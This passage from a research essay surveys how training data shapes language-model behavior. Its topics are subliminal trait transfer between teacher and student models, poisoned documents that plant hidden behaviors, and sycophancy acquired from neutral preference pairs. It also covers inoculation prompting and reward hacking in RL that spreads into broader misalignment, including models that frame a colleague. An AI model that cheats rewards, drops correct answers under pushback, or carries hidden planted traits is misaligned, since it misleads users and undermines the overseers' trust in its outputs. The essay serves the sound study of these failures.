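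There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss for the teacher's new trait, such as loving owls. One small training step moves the teacher's weights by $-\alpha g$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number lists change with its weights. The teacher's outputs on these lists then differ from the student's by about $-\alpha Jg$. If the student takes a step to close that gap, its weights move by

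$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\alpha\,J^{\top}J\,g,$$

where $\eta$ is the student's learning rate, and its own loss for the trait changes by about

$$g\cdot\Delta\theta=-\eta\alpha\,\lVert Jg\rVert^2\le 0.$$

A squared length is never negative, so copying the teacher's numbers either moves the student toward loving owls or has no effect on the trait, regardless of what the numbers mean.

For example, a model might have two weights, both starting at 0. Its fondness for owls is $\theta_1+2\theta_2$, and its output on a number list is $\theta_1+\theta_2$. Owl training moves the teacher's weights to (1, 2), which raises its fondness to 5 and its output to 3. The student's output depends equally on both weights, so it matches the teacher's output by moving to (1.5, 1.5), which raises its fondness for owls to 4.5. In a different model, fondness for owls might be $\theta_1-2\theta_2$, and copying the same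 output would lower it to −1.5.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to longer training, where the guarantee weakens because the two models drift apart. The paper tests the argument on a small network that learns to read handwritten digits and has some extra, untrained outputs. A student that only copies these extra outputs, on images of random noise, learns to classify real digits well above chance, provided it starts from the same weights as the teacher.

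The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and many traits barely transfer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a way to predict which traits will transfer. They measured how the teacher's system prompt shifts its activations, then added the same shift to the untrained model. Across 16 animals, the rate at which the shifted model named an animal correlated at 0.75 with the rate at which a trained student named it. The shift had no effect for four of the animals, and the students did not learn those traits either.

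That counts as a forecast because it requires no training, but it uses the teacher's system prompt, which someone with only the number sequences would not know. The Data2Behavior forecasts used only the training examples and were far less reliable for hidden preferences.

### Counts instead of shares

Data mixtures are described by each source's share of the total, but a model's behavior can depend on the absolute number of documents instead. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of different sizes, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text.

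In subliminal learning, the number of different examples matters more than the total number of readings. Feng and colleagues trained some student models on 10,000 sequences 40 times (400,000 readings) and others on 25,800 sequences twice (51,600 readings). At higher LoRA ranks, the first group picked up less of the teacher's preference than the second. Both training sets consisted entirely of number sequences. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports stronger transfer with more data from the teacher, in models that process images as well as text.

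### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Subliminal learning experiments use artificial data, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a real training pipeline. The researchers asked models 1,000 factual questions that they could answer correctly, then challenged the answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

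Nothing in the DPO data appears to teach sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs involve a conversation with more than one turn. In 11 of those, the user makes a factual correction, and in none of the 11 does the model give up a right answer. A language-model judge found that 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had conveyed. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Someone who read the pairs closely would probably have predicted a small drop in sycophancy.

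The sycophancy rate depended on which models had written the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the large Qwen model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate from 12% before DPO to 35%. Training on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped lowered it from 12% to 0.6%.

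The researchers then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. If $s_C$ is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred responses and $s_R$ the rate of the other, then

$$\ln(s_C/s_R)$$

explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' sycophancy. For the two Qwen models, the value is $\ln 22.5\approx 3.1$. It is −3.1 with the labels swapped, and it would be 0 for two equally sycophantic writers. A developer can compute the ratio before training, without reading any of the data. However, the 76% comes from fitting a line to the results, not from predicting new ones. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a gap in ability between the writers.

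The signal for sycophancy seems to be spread thinly over the whole data set. Blank and colleagues tried the activation method that Goodfire had used to find the pairs behind OLMo 2's harmful compliance, but removing even the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Random samples of 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the data, were enough to produce the full effect. The comparison between responses also mattered, since SFT on the preferred responses alone caused less than half the increase that DPO did.

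Yang and colleagues, who also studied Olmo 3, had found that nearly all of its sycophancy was present before preference training. The disagreement may come from the two teams' different questions and forms of pushback, so the jump from 12% to 32% may not hold for other tests of sycophancy. The swapped labels are stronger evidence about the writers, because the prompts and responses stayed the same.

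### Good examples carried into the wrong context

A model trained only on good advice may still apply that advice where it doesn't belong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of behavior that suited its setting, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding. They then asked the models about settings where the same behavior would be wrong, such as hiring. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of misaligned answers among the four models.

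| Training examples | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of app users | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Risky acts by animals or soldiers | Physical safety of people | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

A safety filter would not have helped, because the researchers had already used a judge model to remove misaligned training examples. The damage was also narrow, unlike in emergent misalignment. No fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on the eight standard questions used to test for that effect, so a general safety test would have missed the problem.

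The researchers wrote the test questions to mirror the training examples, so these rates show only what can happen. Rewording the questions lowered the rates but left them well above the original models'. Some evidence also comes from ordinary data. In Dolly, a public instruction set, the researchers found 391 examples that ask the model to pick from a list, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Training on these examples made models more willing to choose between groups of job applicants than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

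Here, the description of the data leaves out which other situations the model treats as similar. Before fine-tuning, questions about research data and questions about app users produced very similar activations, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. When the researchers pushed the two sets of activations apart during fine-tuning, misalignment fell in most cases. The models also learned the training answers slightly less well, which could explain some of the drop.

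Behavior also depends on what the data set lacks. Adding 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the privacy problem, but adding 50 good answers about private data brought it back down to its original rate. A developer could compare activations before training to find risky settings, but would first have to think of the settings to compare.

### The same responses under a different instruction

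Adding one instruction to the training prompts can change what a model learns from the same responses. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When the training prompts also included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish," the model almost never used Spanish when tested without the instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. Using an instruction about capitals instead reduced the capitals but not the Spanish.

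The technique also works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code greatly reduced the broad misbehavior, but the models still wrote insecure code. Tan and colleagues think this explains a control result from the original experiment, in which training on insecure code caused little of this misbehavior when the users in the examples had asked for the code for teaching purposes.

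Training changes a model only as far as the model's existing predictions fall short of the examples. Suppose a model begins an answer in Spanish with a probability of 1%, and the instruction raises this to 90%. Without the instruction, training has to make Spanish up to 100 times as likely. With it, there is almost nothing left to learn. Bhalla and colleagues describe how much an instruction $s$ explains a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

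$$\log\pi_0(y\mid x,s)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities of the model before training. In the example, this is $\ln(0.9/0.01)\approx 4.5$.

If this account is right, the instructions that best produce a behavior in the untrained model should also best prevent the model from learning it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in five cases. In four, how strongly an instruction produced the behavior correlated with how well it prevented learning at between 0.57 and 0.90, explaining 32% to 81% of the variance. In the fifth, no instruction made the untrained model misbehave, so the correlation could not be calculated. Small changes in wording could also have a large effect. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

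The protection isn't complete. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt they hadn't used in training, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out broad misbehavior in the treated models.

### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts supply much of the training text, so two runs with the same tasks and reward can end up with very different data. Suppose a coding task has a loophole that a model finds once in 100,000 attempts, and training includes 50,000 attempts. The model will find the loophole in about 39% of runs. Once it does, the reward makes cheating more common, so later training data will contain many examples of it. In the other 61% of runs, the data will contain no examples, even though the developer specified the same training.

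In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. They taught models about possible hacks, through a prompt or synthetic documents, then trained them on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in production. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that the Anthropic models that learned to hack also became misaligned on unrelated tests.

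Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. When information about the hacks came only from documents, both Olmo models learned to use them, but both of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did not. The tasks and rewards were the same for all four, so the starting model determined whether the training data would contain cheating.

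The broader misalignment was much less consistent than the hacking. Two runs of Olmo 3 7B with different seeds both learned to hack, but one framed a colleague in 65% of test cases and the other in 39%. Their misalignment rates averaged over all six tests were closer, at 12.8% and 10.0%. Training on the documents had already raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in theirs.

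Later work suggests that both the effect and its variability are real. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used four or five runs per condition and again found that reward hacking increased misalignment. An instruction that permitted the hacking reduced the misalignment, as in the fine-tuning experiments. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes runs whose misalignment varied so much that their average is misleading. A forecaster with a perfect record of the tasks, documents and rewards would still be unsure which kind of run to expect.

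### Does adding the model make the claim empty?

Someone who thinks data determine behavior can accept all of these results and argue that researchers have been describing the data in the wrong terms. Whether a response is surprising, or whether two questions are alike, depends on the model, so a useful description of the data has to be specific to a model.

Logit-linear selection is a description of this kind. It scores a preference pair by how much a system prompt, such as one asking for sycophancy, increases a model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. If the chosen response is normally twice as likely as the rejected one, and six times as likely under the prompt, the score is $\ln 6-\ln 2\approx 1.1$. The pair may have no visible connection to sycophancy. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on high-scoring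 pairs increased sycophancy or misalignment in several different student models. The paper also applies the method in reverse, searching for the system prompt that best accounts for a given set of pairs. The search often revealed the hidden trait, while randomly chosen pairs almost always led to generic prompts.

An obvious objection is that the claim that behavior can be predicted from a description of the data becomes empty if that description can refer to the model. The description "data that make this model sycophantic" would predict sycophancy perfectly but would be useless. If the description can also include the starting weights and the training method, the claim becomes the trivial one that data, code and seed together determine the result.

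The objection doesn't apply to measurements that are taken before training and could turn out to be wrong. Logit-linear selection meets that standard, and it has failed a test. Blank and colleagues used it to pick the 25,000 most sycophantic pairs from the Qwen-written part of Olmo 3's data, but training on them raised sycophancy by less than 3 points more than training on random pairs did. The activation shifts that predict which animals transfer and the instructions that predict inoculation could also have failed their tests, but they passed.

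But the objection holds against the stronger claim that data matter instead of the model. In the digit experiment, two small networks are trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and only the one that shares the teacher's starting weights learns from the teacher's extra outputs. This counts against the reply that including the base model only adds more data to the description because the model is itself a product of its pretraining data.

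Describing data relative to a model is also practical mainly for fine-tuning, where the developer has the starting model and can test how it responds to the new examples. At the start of pretraining, the weights are random and the model can't follow an instruction or prefer one response to another, so a developer can't use its responses to predict how the corpus will shape the model's values.
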